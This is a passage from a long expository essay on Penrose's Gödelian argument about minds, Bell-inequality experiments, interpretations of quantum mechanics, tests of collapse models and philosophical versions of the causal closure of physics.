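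Penrose's other argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F. It is easiest to follow in the first person, where "I am F" means that F contains every method of proof I could ever use.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. If we add the statement "I am F" to F, the larger system F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. I worked this out from "I am F" by my own methods, all of which F contains. So F′ can work it out as well.
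5. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than Lucas's, but located the fault in step 2, where I claim to know that my methods are sound. That claim leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner who isn't a machine. The reasoner need only be able to do arithmetic, draw simple conclusions about its own beliefs, and be certain that these beliefs are consistent. We can construct a sentence D, much as Gödel constructed G, that is equivalent to "I do not believe D". The reasoner can work out that believing D would make its beliefs inconsistent. It is certain that they are consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe D. But that conclusion is equivalent to D, so it now believes D, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

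In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) limited the argument to statements that a particular Turing machine never halts. D does not have this form, so the contradiction Chalmers found does not arise. Penrose imagined a reasoner that asserts such statements exactly when they are true and can privately trust itself without inconsistency.

This imagined reasoner has solved the halting problem, so it is not a machine. The example shows that a non-computable mind could be certain of its own soundness, but not that human minds have this certainty. If mathematicians are machines, one could write a program that runs their reasoning, watches every machine that they declare will never halt, and stops if one of them does. This program never halts exactly when the mathematicians are never wrong. The claim that it never halts is a statement of Penrose's restricted kind, and if the mathematicians are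 sound, Gödel's theorem implies that their own methods can't prove it. Someone who thinks that people are machines can therefore accept the restricted argument and conclude that people can't be certain of their soundness.

The argument depends on whether mathematicians have that certainty. Penrose says that the whole purpose of a proof is to produce belief, so anyone who uses a method of proof must trust it. But a mathematician can trust each familiar method without knowing that all humanly possible methods together will never lead to an error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake for 11 years. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that only "unassailable" truths count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague. If a result counts as unassailable only once all its errors have been found,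 mathematicians can't use the label to establish their own soundness today.

At the 2016 debate, Penrose suggested replacing the argument from Gödel with one from evolution. He argued that an algorithm for finding mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger, so natural selection must have produced a general ability to understand, which mathematicians later put to use. Aaronson replied that claims about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. The argument also assumes that general understanding can't be an algorithm, which is what it was supposed to establish.

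### From mathematics to consciousness

Penrose argues that if mathematicians do something that no computer can, and their brains are physical, then some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable. He proposes that this process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that the argument about mathematics bears on physics, even if it is sound. One difficulty is that humanity has so far produced only finitely many theorems, and, as with world B, a finite record can't show that the process behind it is uncomputable. Lucas dismissed a similar objection because he was concerned with what a mind could do in principle. But a claim about what mathematicians could do with unlimited time is hard to use as evidence about their actual brains.

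Uncomputable physics would matter to consciousness only if experience depended on an uncomputable process. Such a process could exist in nature, and even affect what people say and do, without experience depending on it. For example, a brain might use one to solve hard problems while its experiences depended entirely on computable activity.

Penrose gives little reason to accept this premise. He was drawn to new physics partly because it is hard to see why carrying out a computation should feel like anything. Chalmers points out that it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in microtubules should feel like anything. Aaronson makes a similar point about a device that solves the halting problem, which seems to him as "robotic" as a Turing machine. He likens giving the brain such a device to a big hardware upgrade.

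The view that consciousness is more than computation does not require uncomputable physics. Penrose describes, but rejects, the position that a computer could simulate everything the brain does but the simulation would not be aware.

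## Is quantum chance real? The experiments

Two atoms with identical wave functions can give different results in the same measurement. Either nothing determines the result in advance, as in world C, or something missing from the wave function does.

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, meaning that its description omits part of reality. This sense of "incomplete" is unrelated to causal closure or Gödel's theorems. Their argument is easiest to follow in a version by the physicist David Bohm. A molecule with no spin breaks into two atoms, which fly apart, one to each of two experimenters, Alice and Bob. Spin is a quantum kind of rotation, and measuring it along any direction gives "up" or "down". The total spin stays zero, so if Alice and Bob measure along the same direction, they always get opposite results.

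Alice can therefore measure her atom and predict Bob's result with certainty. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen assumed that nothing she does can change Bob's distant atom. They also assumed that if someone can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the object, something real in the object corresponds to that quantity. If both assumptions hold, Bob's result was definite before Alice measured her atom. She could have chosen any direction, so Bob's atom must have had a definite result for every direction. The wave function contains none of these results. Physicists call such missing facts hidden variables.

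### The CHSH inequality

In 1964 the physicist John Bell discovered that experiments could test this idea. Most of these experiments use the CHSH inequality, a 1969 version of Bell's inequality named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt.

A source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each of them chooses between two detector settings, 1 and 2, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. If the results exist in advance, each pair carries four numbers: X₁ and X₂ for Alice's two settings, and Y₁ and Y₂ for Bob's. For any pair,

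X₁Y₁ + X₁Y₂ + X₂Y₁ − X₂Y₂ = X₁(Y₁ + Y₂) + X₂(Y₁ − Y₂).

Y₁ and Y₂ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs, called S, can't exceed 2.

This assumes locality, meaning that no influence travels faster than light. Otherwise Alice's result at setting 1 could depend on the setting Bob has just chosen, and a single number X₁ could not describe it. The test also requires the settings to be free. Nobody can measure all four numbers on one pair, so experimenters estimate each product from the pairs that happened to be measured at the two settings it involves. Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026), in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*, explain that this works only if the settings are statistically independent of the numbers the pairs carry.

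Quantum mechanics predicts a larger S for entangled particles, whose shared wave function can't be separated into one for each particle. Photons can be entangled in their polarisation, the direction in which light vibrates. For two photons in a suitable entangled state, measured with polarisers at an angle θ to each other, the average product of the results is cos 2θ. Alice sets her polariser to 0° or 45°, and Bob sets his to 22.5° or −22.5°. In three of the four combinations, the angles differ by 22.5° and the average is 0.707. In the fourth, which is subtracted in S, they differ by 67.5° and the average is −0.707. S is then 4 × 0.707, or 2√2 (about 2.83). In 1980 the mathematician Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum state can give a larger S.

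### The loophole-free tests

In 1982 the French physicist Alain Aspect and colleagues measured S = 2.697 ± 0.015 with pairs of photons. But for decades every experiment left a loophole. If the settings change too slowly, a signal could carry Alice's choice to Bob's particle in time to affect his result. If many particles go undetected, the detected ones may not be representative.

Three groups closed both loopholes in 2015. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart on a university campus in Delft. Each electron emitted a photon, and the two photons met at a station between the diamonds. A certain pattern of detections there showed that the electrons had become entangled. This happened only about once in 150 million attempts, but the pattern identified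 the successful attempts, and measuring the electrons then gave a result every time. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the diamonds, and each side chose its setting and finished its measurement within that time.

After 245 trials over 220 hours, S was 2.42 ± 0.20. Under a local theory, the chance of a result at least this strong would be 3.9%. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (Hensen, Kalb and colleagues, 2016) reports a second run, which brought the combined value to 2.38 ± 0.14.

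The other two groups used photons and got much stronger statistics. They tested a related inequality and counted missed photons as results, so they needed no assumption about the sample. This test can reveal a violation only if the detectors register more than two-thirds of the photons. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015), in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, registered 76% and 79% at two stations 58 metres apart under the Hofburg castle in Vienna. The probability of their result under a local theory is at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹. At the US standards institute NIST, Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015), in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, placed their detectors 185 metres apart and put the corresponding probability at 2.3 × 10⁻⁷.

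Not every reported figure has held up as well. In 2017 a group in Munich reported a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for entangled atoms, but Gill and colleagues put it at 7%. Giustina and colleagues note that when the probability is as small as theirs, an error in the apparatus is a more realistic worry than a statistical fluke. So it helps that different kinds of equipment agree. In 2023 *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* reported S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033 from over a million trials, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

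Newer experiments close narrower loopholes. In one common design, experimenters discard half of the combinations of settings, results and photon paths, and a local theory can then explain the data that remain. *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) describes a photon test that avoids this problem.

### Settings from quasars and from people

These tests mostly used random number generators to choose the settings. If something in the past influenced both the generators and the particles, a local theory could still explain the results. Shalm and colleagues say that no experiment can fully exclude this, because the pasts of any two events on Earth overlap. The NIST group made such an influence less plausible by combining two physical generators with a fixed list of bits, so that a common cause would have to correlate the particles with all three. *The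 deep space quantum link* reports that the bits came from popular films and the digits of π.

*Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on the Canary island of La Palma that used light from quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, to choose the measurement settings. Two telescopes pointed at quasars in different parts of the sky, and each setting depended on whether the latest photon was redder or bluer than a certain wavelength. The light for Alice's settings had travelled for 7.8 billion years and the light for Bob's for 12.2 billion. S was 2.65, which is 9.3 standard deviations above the local limit. Any common cause would have to have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago. The result depends on the assumption that the detected photons were a fair sample.

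Bell had suggested using human choices. On 30 November 2016, people around the world played an online game in which they tried to type unpredictable zeros and ones while an algorithm tried to guess them. Abellán, Acín and colleagues sent about 97 million of these choices, from some 100,000 people, to 13 experiments on five continents (*Challenging local realism with human choices*, 2018). The players typed zero 52% of the time and switched between digits too often, but these patterns don't matter as long as the choices are independent of the particles. The results contradicted local theories.

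People are too slow to close the locality loophole, since light crosses the Earth in 43 milliseconds. According to *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019), most of the 13 experiments also needed further assumptions. And a determinist will say that a player's choice has physical causes, just as a generator's output does. Abellán and colleagues therefore conclude only that if human will is free and nothing can send messages faster than light, some physical events are impossible to predict.

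### What the tests exclude

The experiments rule out theories in which each measurement has a single result, no influence travels faster than light, and the settings are independent of the particles. Such theories fail whether they are deterministic or involve real chance. If each particle's result were chosen at random at the detector, the statistics would be the same as if a result for each setting had been chosen at random in advance. The pair would then carry four numbers again, and S couldn't exceed 2. So real chance isn't enough to explain the results, and they don't rule out determinism by itself.

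The experiments do limit prediction. Suppose someone knew in advance how each pair would respond to every combination of settings. Since S exceeds 2, Alice's result must depend on Bob's setting for some pairs, or his on hers. Knowing which pairs these were would make it possible to send a message faster than light by changing the distant setting. If such messages are impossible, nobody can have this knowledge, even if the results are determined.

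Physicists disagree about which assumption to give up. Gill, Helland and Jongejan accept the same mathematics and data, but each reaches a different position. Gill accepts irreducible chance, while Jongejan proposes a new kind of hidden variable.

### Bohm's theory

Bohm's theory, which he published in 1952 after earlier work by the French physicist Louis de Broglie, gives up locality. Particles always have definite positions, and the complete state consists of these positions and the wave function Ψ. The wave function always follows Schrödinger's equation and never collapses. It also guides the particles. The velocity of particle *k* is

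v*ₖ* = (ħ/m*ₖ*) Im(∇*ₖ*Ψ/Ψ),

where m*ₖ* is its mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇*ₖ*Ψ is the rate at which Ψ changes as that particle's position changes, and Im takes the imaginary part. In effect, the particle moves in the direction in which the phase of the wave increases, and the steeper the increase, the faster it moves. The right-hand side depends on where all the particles are at that moment. If two particles are entangled, a measurement on one can therefore change the velocity of the other at once, however far apart they are.

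The whole state fixes the future except where Ψ is zero, because the particles' velocities are undefined there. In 1995 the mathematical physicist Karin Berndl and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of forces, almost no starting arrangement of particles ever reaches such a point.

An observer could still predict only probabilities. Allori and Bricmont, who favour this theory, explain that if particles start out distributed according to the square of Ψ's size, they stay distributed that way, and the Born rule follows. An instrument consists of particles with the same distribution, so no instrument can locate a particle more precisely than the rule allows. They add that Laplace's intelligence could know the exact positions, because it could learn them without interacting with anything.

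The main problem with Bohm's theory is that it conflicts with relativity. Instant influence seems to need a universal "now", which relativity doesn't have. Bohm's supporters can add one, but no experiment could reveal it. In July 2025 a group studying quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers they lack the energy to cross, argued that the speed they measured did not fit Bohm's theory. But the theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics for every experiment, so it can't be refuted by a result that ordinary quantum mechanics explains.

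### Many worlds

In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the wave function never collapses and that nothing needs to be added to it. Suppose an atom's wave function has coefficients of 0.6 for "up" and 0.8 for "down". When someone measures it, the wave function of the atom and the observer together becomes

0.6 × (up, and the observer sees "up") + 0.8 × (down, and the observer sees "down").

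In the many-worlds interpretation, both results of a measurement occur, each to a different version of the observer. The two parts of the quantum state, called worlds, soon stop affecting each other in practice. Bell's argument doesn't apply because it assumes that each measurement has one result.

The state here is the wave function of the universe, and Schrödinger's equation gives it exactly one future. An observer who knew the whole wave function would know that both results were going to occur. But neither the observer nor Laplace's intelligence could answer the question "Which one will I see?", because each later version of the observer has an equal claim to be that "I".

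It's hard to say what a probability of 36% means if both results are certain to occur. Counting the two versions gives 50% each. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that a rational person who expects to split should bet according to the Born rule. Critics reply that advice about betting doesn't explain why the frequencies in laboratories match the rule. If the critics are right, many worlds doesn't explain the evidence that supports quantum mechanics, but it's still deterministic.

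### Collapse theories

Other physicists change Schrödinger's equation so that collapse is a real process. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that every particle's wave function shrinks at random moments to a width of about 10⁻⁷ metres. A single particle collapses at a rate of 10⁻¹⁶ per second, or about once in 300 million years. But a pointer on a measuring device contains about 10²³ particles, so one of them collapses about every tenth of a microsecond. If the pointer is in a superposition of two positions, all its particles are entangled, so one particle's collapse puts the whole pointer in one position. A later version called continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL) replaces the sudden jumps with constant random noise.

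In these theories, chance is real. The same complete state can have different futures, with definite probabilities, and even Laplace's intelligence could not predict which will happen. The theories are also non-local, because a collapse on Alice's side immediately affects the state on Bob's.

### Superdeterminism

Superdeterminism keeps locality and single results but drops the assumption that experimenters choose their settings independently of the particles' hidden variables. In this view, the same past fixes both, with exactly the correlations needed for S to exceed 2.

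This goes well beyond ordinary determinism. A computer that calculates the digits of π is deterministic, but nobody expects those digits to match the properties of a photon in the next room. In the La Palma experiment, the colour of light that left a quasar billions of years ago would have to be correlated with photons that a crystal emitted microseconds before the measurement. Critics add that this kind of correlation would undermine experiments in general. For example, a drug trial that assigns patients by coin toss is informative only if the tosses are independent of the patients' health.

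Supporters include Hossenfelder and the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who thinks the world may be a cellular automaton at the smallest scale. They reply that the correlations would show up only in quantum systems. Hossenfelder has suggested checking whether repeated measurements on very small, cold systems give more similar results than quantum mechanics allows.

If superdeterminism is true, the complete state of the world fixes the future, including what experimenters choose to measure. How much an observer could predict would depend on the details, and nobody has yet worked out a superdeterministic theory that reproduces all of quantum mechanics. If someone did, observers could presumably still predict only the usual probabilities. The quasar results make superdeterminism look very contrived, though they don't strictly refute it.

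### The free will theorem

In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen announced their "free will theorem". They argued that if nothing in the past determines which settings the experimenters choose, then nothing in the past determines how the particles respond.

The proof uses entangled particles whose squared spin gives 0 or 1 when measured along any direction. Along any three perpendicular directions, exactly one result is 0. Alice measures three perpendicular directions and Bob measures one. If his direction is among hers, they get the same result for it. Suppose the past determines how the particles would respond to every choice. By locality, Bob's result can depend only on his own direction, so there is a definite 0 or 1 for every direction he might choose. Alice would find the same numbers, because their results always match, so any three perpendicular directions must have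 exactly one 0 among them. But there is a list of 33 directions for which no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies this rule. Kochen and Ernst Specker first proved this kind of result in 1967, with a longer list.

A determinist will reject the starting assumption, since a choice that nothing in the past determines already violates determinism. The proof needs only a weaker assumption, that the settings are independent of the particles. But then it excludes only local determinism, as Bell had already done, and still doesn't rule out Bohm's theory. The mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein and colleagues made this objection in 2010. They also rejected Conway and Kochen's claim that the theorem rules out theories with real chance.

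The name is misleading too, because it calls a particle "free" if its response is undetermined, and a truly random die would be free in the same sense. Allori and Bricmont make a similar point about people. If the laws gave someone a 40% chance of typing one sentence and a 60% chance of typing another, the outcome would be undetermined, but the person still wouldn't control it.

### A survey of physicists

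In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had published on quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a conference for the theory's centenary. More than 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* gives the results:

| Favoured interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic (the theory describes knowledge, not reality) | 17% |
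| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | 7% |
| Collapse theories | 4% |
| Relational (states describe only relations between systems) | 4% |

The Copenhagen interpretation goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, who held that a particle's properties are not fixed until someone measures them. In a survey, 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it merely adequate or useful. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a similar spread of views among junior and senior researchers.

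About 22% therefore prefer a theory in which the whole state fixes the future, either many worlds or Bohm's. This figure reflects the opinions of physicists who chose to answer and isn't evidence about whether the world is deterministic. About 58% expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations.

### Searching for collapse

Collapse theories are the easiest to test, because they predict effects that ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't. Each collapse gives particles a slight random push, so matter should warm up very slowly and charged particles should give off faint radiation. Finding either effect would refute Bohm's theory and many worlds in their present forms. It would not quite prove that chance is real, since the noise behind the collapses might have a deterministic source.

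One family of theories links collapse to gravity. Penrose and the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi separately proposed that an object in a superposition of two positions collapses after a time of about

τ = ħ/E,

where E measures the difference between the gravitational fields of the two positions. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, calculate that a mirror with a mass of a trillionth of a kilogram would collapse within 2 to 13 thousandths of a second in one proposed experiment. Nobody has yet kept anything so heavy in a suitable superposition for that long.

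If particles were points, E would be infinite and collapse would be instant. The theory therefore spreads each particle's mass over a region of size R₀, and a smaller R₀ means stronger collapse. An R₀ of 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a nucleus, would warm a gas by nearly 9 degrees a day, which clearly doesn't happen. Diósi treats R₀ as a constant to be measured. Penrose identifies it with the spread of the particle's own wave function, which for a nucleus in cold germanium is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres.

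Donadi and colleagues looked for the radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock above blocks almost all cosmic rays. They put a germanium detector inside copper and lead shielding and recorded 576 events in about 62 days, compared with 506 expected from ordinary radioactivity. By their formula, Penrose's value of R₀ would have produced about 140,000 more events. They concluded that R₀ must be greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres.

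The experiment excluded a combination of Penrose's value for R₀ and Diósi's equation for how collapse unfolds. Several members of the original team, including Diósi, explain this in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), correcting some later accounts that described gravity-related collapse as ruled out. Penrose has never supplied an equation for how collapse unfolds, and his argument doesn't predict any radiation, so the formula for τ remains untested.

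The strongest radiation limits now come from XENONnT, a dark matter detector at Gran Sasso containing several tonnes of liquid xenon. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) found no significant excess of X-rays and raised the lower limit on R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. There is also an upper limit, because if R₀ were too large, collapse would be too slow to explain why people never see objects in two places. For an object about a hundredth of a millimetre across to collapse within the time the eye can resolve, R₀ must be below about 10⁻⁷ metres.

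The same data are the first to exclude the values Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber originally proposed, by 9.1 standard deviations. If the collapse width is 10⁻⁷ metres, the rate must be below 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second, a little over a third of their proposed rate.

All these radiation limits assume that the noise is equally strong at every frequency, including the very high frequencies that produce X-rays. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026) points out that a theory whose noise fades at high frequencies can easily evade these limits. Slower systems, such as a tiny vibrating beam, clouds of cold atoms, and the free-floating test masses of the LISA Pathfinder spacecraft, give limits that survive this change but are much weaker. The paper estimates that its own method, which uses a gas of cold atoms, could limit the rate to 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per second after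 several upgrades, still about 200,000 times the rate originally proposed.

In 2007 the physicist Stephen Adler proposed a much higher collapse rate, about 10⁻⁸ per second, high enough for collapse to occur already when light forms an image on photographic film. *Taming a macroscopic free mass through continuous quantum measurement* (2026) reported that the small twisting motions of a large suspended mass rule out part of Adler's range at low frequencies. If the noise fades at high frequencies, the original, weaker proposal still predicts effects far too small for current instruments to detect.

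## Do physical events have only physical causes?

Causal closure can hold even if quantum chance is real, as long as physical causes fix the probabilities. It fails if something non-physical changes what happens or how likely it is, as the outside influence does in world D. The most familiar candidate is a mind. Someone decides to raise an arm, nerve cells fire, and the arm goes up. Earlier physical events may account for all of this, or the decision may add a non-physical influence.

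### Versions of the principle

Philosophers state closure in several ways, and some leave plenty of room for a non-physical mind. Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, distinguishes three. The weakest is that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. A stronger one is that physical effects have only physical causes. The strongest, from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, is that no causal chain crosses between the physical and the non-physical. Kim's version even rules out a broken bone causing a non-physical pain, which evidence about how matter moves could hardly establish.

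The weakest version of closure doesn't cover quantum events that lack a sufficient cause, so a non-physical mind might influence them without violating it. The usual remedy is to count a cause as sufficient if it fixes the chances of its effects. Suppose a nerve cell's physical surroundings give it a 50% chance of firing, but a non-physical mind makes it fire exactly when the person decides to move. If the person decides to move half the time, the cell still fires half the time overall. But in physically identical situations, the cell is now certain to fire on some occasions and certain not to on others, so physical causes no longer fix the chances, and closure fails.

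Even with this repair, the weakest version allows an effect with a sufficient physical cause to have a second, non-physical cause. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, notes that physics alone can't rule this out. Most philosophers reject such duplication as extravagant.

A non-physical mental event could also come between a physical cause and its physical effect. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, imagines a brain event 100 milliseconds before a movement. It causes a non-physical mental event 10 milliseconds later, which helps to cause the movement. The brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, so the weak principle holds, even though the movement would not have happened without the mental event.

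One could require a sufficient physical cause at every moment when the movement has any cause. Lowe replies that there are infinitely many such moments, so it is hard to get evidence that each has one. The requirement also allows a mental event to occur at the same instant as the brain event that causes it. Lowe adds a stranger case, in which a mind causes no physical event directly but makes it the case that one physical event causes another. Lowe's only example is a god choosing which world to create, and it is hard to see how a human mind could do anything similar.

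In *Closing in on Causal Closure*, Garcia (2014) concludes that a version of causal closure strong enough to exclude mental links in the causal chain must require physical events to have a direct cause whose physical properties alone are enough to produce them. Otherwise a brain event might produce a movement partly because of its electrical properties and partly because of how it feels.

| Version | Allows chance? | Allows extra non-physical causes? | Excludes influence from a non-physical mind? |
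|---|---|---|---|
| Every caused physical event has a sufficient physical cause | With the added clause | Yes | No |
| The same, at every moment when the event has a cause | With the added clause | Duplicates and simultaneous links | Not completely |
| Every caused physical event has a direct cause that is sufficient through its physical properties alone (Garcia) | With the added clause | Duplicates only | Yes, apart from duplicates |
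| Physical effects have only physical causes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No causal chain crosses the boundary (Kim) | Yes | No | Yes, and it also excludes physical causes of non-physical experience |

The stronger versions matter because many philosophers use closure to argue that a mind can move a body only if the mind is physical. Lowe objects that assuming the fourth version without independent evidence begs the question against people who believe in non-physical minds.

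If "physical" means whatever physicists eventually describe, closure could be true even in a world where minds are basic ingredients of nature, because physicists would describe minds too. Montero therefore takes "physical" to mean "not mental at the most basic level". Under that definition, experiments could count against closure.

### Heat from living bodies

According to *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Leibniz rejected Descartes's view that an immaterial mind moves the body because that view conflicted with conservation laws. But as late as the early nineteenth century, many scientists thought that living things and minds had special forces that could create motion out of nothing. Vicente, following the philosopher David Papineau, describes how this changed. James Joule's experiments showed that heat is a form of energy, and in 1847 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued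 that every force conserves energy. If a life force could remove an object's weight, someone could lift the object without doing work, restore its weight, and get work out of it as it fell. Repeating this would give a perpetual motion machine.

The German physiologist Max Rubner tested whether living bodies obey the rule by keeping dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures the heat an animal gives off. He compared this heat with the energy their bodies should have released, which he calculated from their food, waste and breath. In results published in 1894, the two totals agreed to within about half a per cent over several weeks.

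The American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues then built a calorimeter for people. A volunteer lived for days in a metal-lined chamber about two metres long, and in some experiments worked on a stationary bicycle. Cold water running through pipes carried the heat away, and the experimenters measured how fast it flowed and how much it warmed up. They kept the inner and outer metal walls at the same temperature so no heat leaked out, and they analysed everything the volunteer ate, excreted and breathed. To check the apparatus, they burned a known amount of alcohol in it. Averaged over many experiments, the energy going in and coming out differed by at most a few tenths of a per cent, though single experiments differed by more.

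This rules out a mind that powers the muscles, but not one that only triggers nerve cells. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, so an error of 0.2% is 0.2 watts. Opening one ion channel, a gate that lets charged atoms into or out of a nerve cell, takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so an undetected 0.2 watts could power about two billion billion openings every second. A calorimeter would also not detect a mind that moved energy from one place in the brain to another without changing the total.

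### Forces inside cells

Some nineteenth-century physiologists, including Justus von Liebig and Johannes Müller, accepted that energy is conserved but still believed in special forces that obeyed this rule. Vicente sets out Papineau's two replies. First, physicists have traced more and more phenomena to a few basic forces. Second, physiologists and biochemists have studied what happens inside cells in great detail without finding any other kind of force. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011) summarises Papineau's view that the evidence became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century.

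In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley calculated how fast a signal should travel along a squid's giant nerve fibre, using their measurements of how electric currents through the fibre's membrane depend on voltage. They got 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Ordinary electricity and chemistry explained the signal well, but Hodgkin and Huxley had removed the fibre from the squid, and an error of 11% could hide a small extra influence.

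Montero doubts that the failure to find mental forces is strong evidence that none exist. Someone who walks through an alley only by day has no evidence about whether a cat sleeps there at night, and physiologists who study only bodily causes may likewise have no evidence about mental ones. Garcia adds that physicists can apply conservation laws to unexplored regions of space because those laws are well established, but neuroscientists have no comparable principle for the unexplored parts of the brain.

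The comparison with the cat favors the case for mental forces too much. If a mind affected when a nerve cell fires, a physiologist who recorded everything reaching that cell would see it fire when its inputs made firing very unlikely, or stay silent when they made firing nearly certain. That is a bodily effect, and physiologists do look for what makes cells fire. But nobody has made such a recording in a conscious brain, so Garcia's point still holds.

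### What conservation laws leave open

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a non-physical mind can't move anything in the brain, because changing a particle's motion takes energy and such a mind has none. This argument relies on the conservation of energy, which holds only under a condition. In 1918 the German mathematician Emmy Noether proved that a system's energy is constant if the laws governing it do not change with time, and its momentum is constant if those laws are the same everywhere in space.

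A particle moving along a line shows how this works. Let its mass be m, its velocity v and its acceleration a, and let its potential energy V depend on both position x and time t. Its total energy is E = ½mv² + V. The rate of change is

dE/dt = v(ma + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t.

Newton's second law gives ma = −∂V/∂x, so the bracket is zero and dE/dt = ∂V/∂t. The energy is therefore constant unless something outside the system changes V.

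If a mind pushed on a brain whenever its owner made a decision, V would depend on time in that brain. Noether's theorem would then give no reason to expect constant energy there, though energy could still be constant elsewhere. Anyone who argues that minds can't act on brains because energy is constant everywhere is therefore assuming that no mind acts this way. A change of energy with no physical source would be evidence of a mental influence, and we again need measurements to find out whether this happens.

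A mind might also act without changing the total amount of energy. Lowe mentions W. D. Hart's proposal that minds have a "psychic energy" that converts into ordinary energy. Vicente imagines a firing nerve cell whose energy briefly becomes non-physical, then becomes physical again and moves an arm. This would look to a physicist like an unusually slow transfer of energy, so it would be detectable. Gibb's *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum* argues that even if there is no non-physical energy, the conservation laws do not establish closure without further claims about how a non-physical thing could affect a physical system.

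*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes how closure could fail without leaving a trace, even if every physical law held. A non-physical substance is about to stop a billiard ball, but a second non-physical substance blocks the first, and the ball rolls into the pocket just as physics predicts. Without the second substance the ball would have stopped, so on some accounts of causation that substance helped cause the ball to reach the pocket. The example relies on two hidden influences that always cancel, so it gives no reason to believe in either, but it does show why physical laws alone don't entail closure. As with determinism, one has to add Ismael's clause, "and nothing else".

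### The Core Theory

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the known laws of physics rule out an unknown influence in the brain. The physicist Frank Wilczek named these laws the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. According to Wilczek's *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), experiments have tested the theory's equations far more accurately, and in far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires.

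The argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) depends on the Core Theory being an effective field theory. Such a theory describes particles as ripples in fields and applies as long as the energy they exchange stays below some limit. Unknown physics above the limit affects what happens below it almost entirely through a few numbers, such as masses and charges, which physicists can measure. By contrast, nobody could tell from Newton's theory of gravity whether it would fail for strong gravity, as it did, or for very weak gravity or antimatter.

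Colliders have tested the theory at energies up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, while the chemical reactions in a brain involve less than 10². The theory's energy limit could make it fail in brains only if physicists had overestimated that limit by a factor of a billion.

If an undiscovered field acted on electrons strongly enough to matter in a nerve cell, colliders would already have produced its particles. This follows from a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. The calculation that gives the rate at which a new particle bounces off an electron also gives the rate at which colliding electrons and positrons, their antiparticles, create such particles. Any particles still undiscovered must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday life. Sensitive balances also show that any new force that acts on all matter much as gravity does, over distances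 of more than about a tenth of a millimetre, must be weaker than gravity, which is itself negligible between two nerve cells.

Carroll's *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* applies similar reasoning to mental properties. An electron has two spin states. If it could also be "happy" or "sad", it would have twice as many states, and electrons would scatter at rates visibly different from those observed. So either all electrons have the same mental state, or mental states are unlike every known physical property.

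Anyone who thinks consciousness changes the behaviour of matter should, in Carroll's view, write down how the equations change. One way is to let the mass m and charge q of each kind of particle depend on its situation S, which includes mental facts:

m → m(S), q → q(S).

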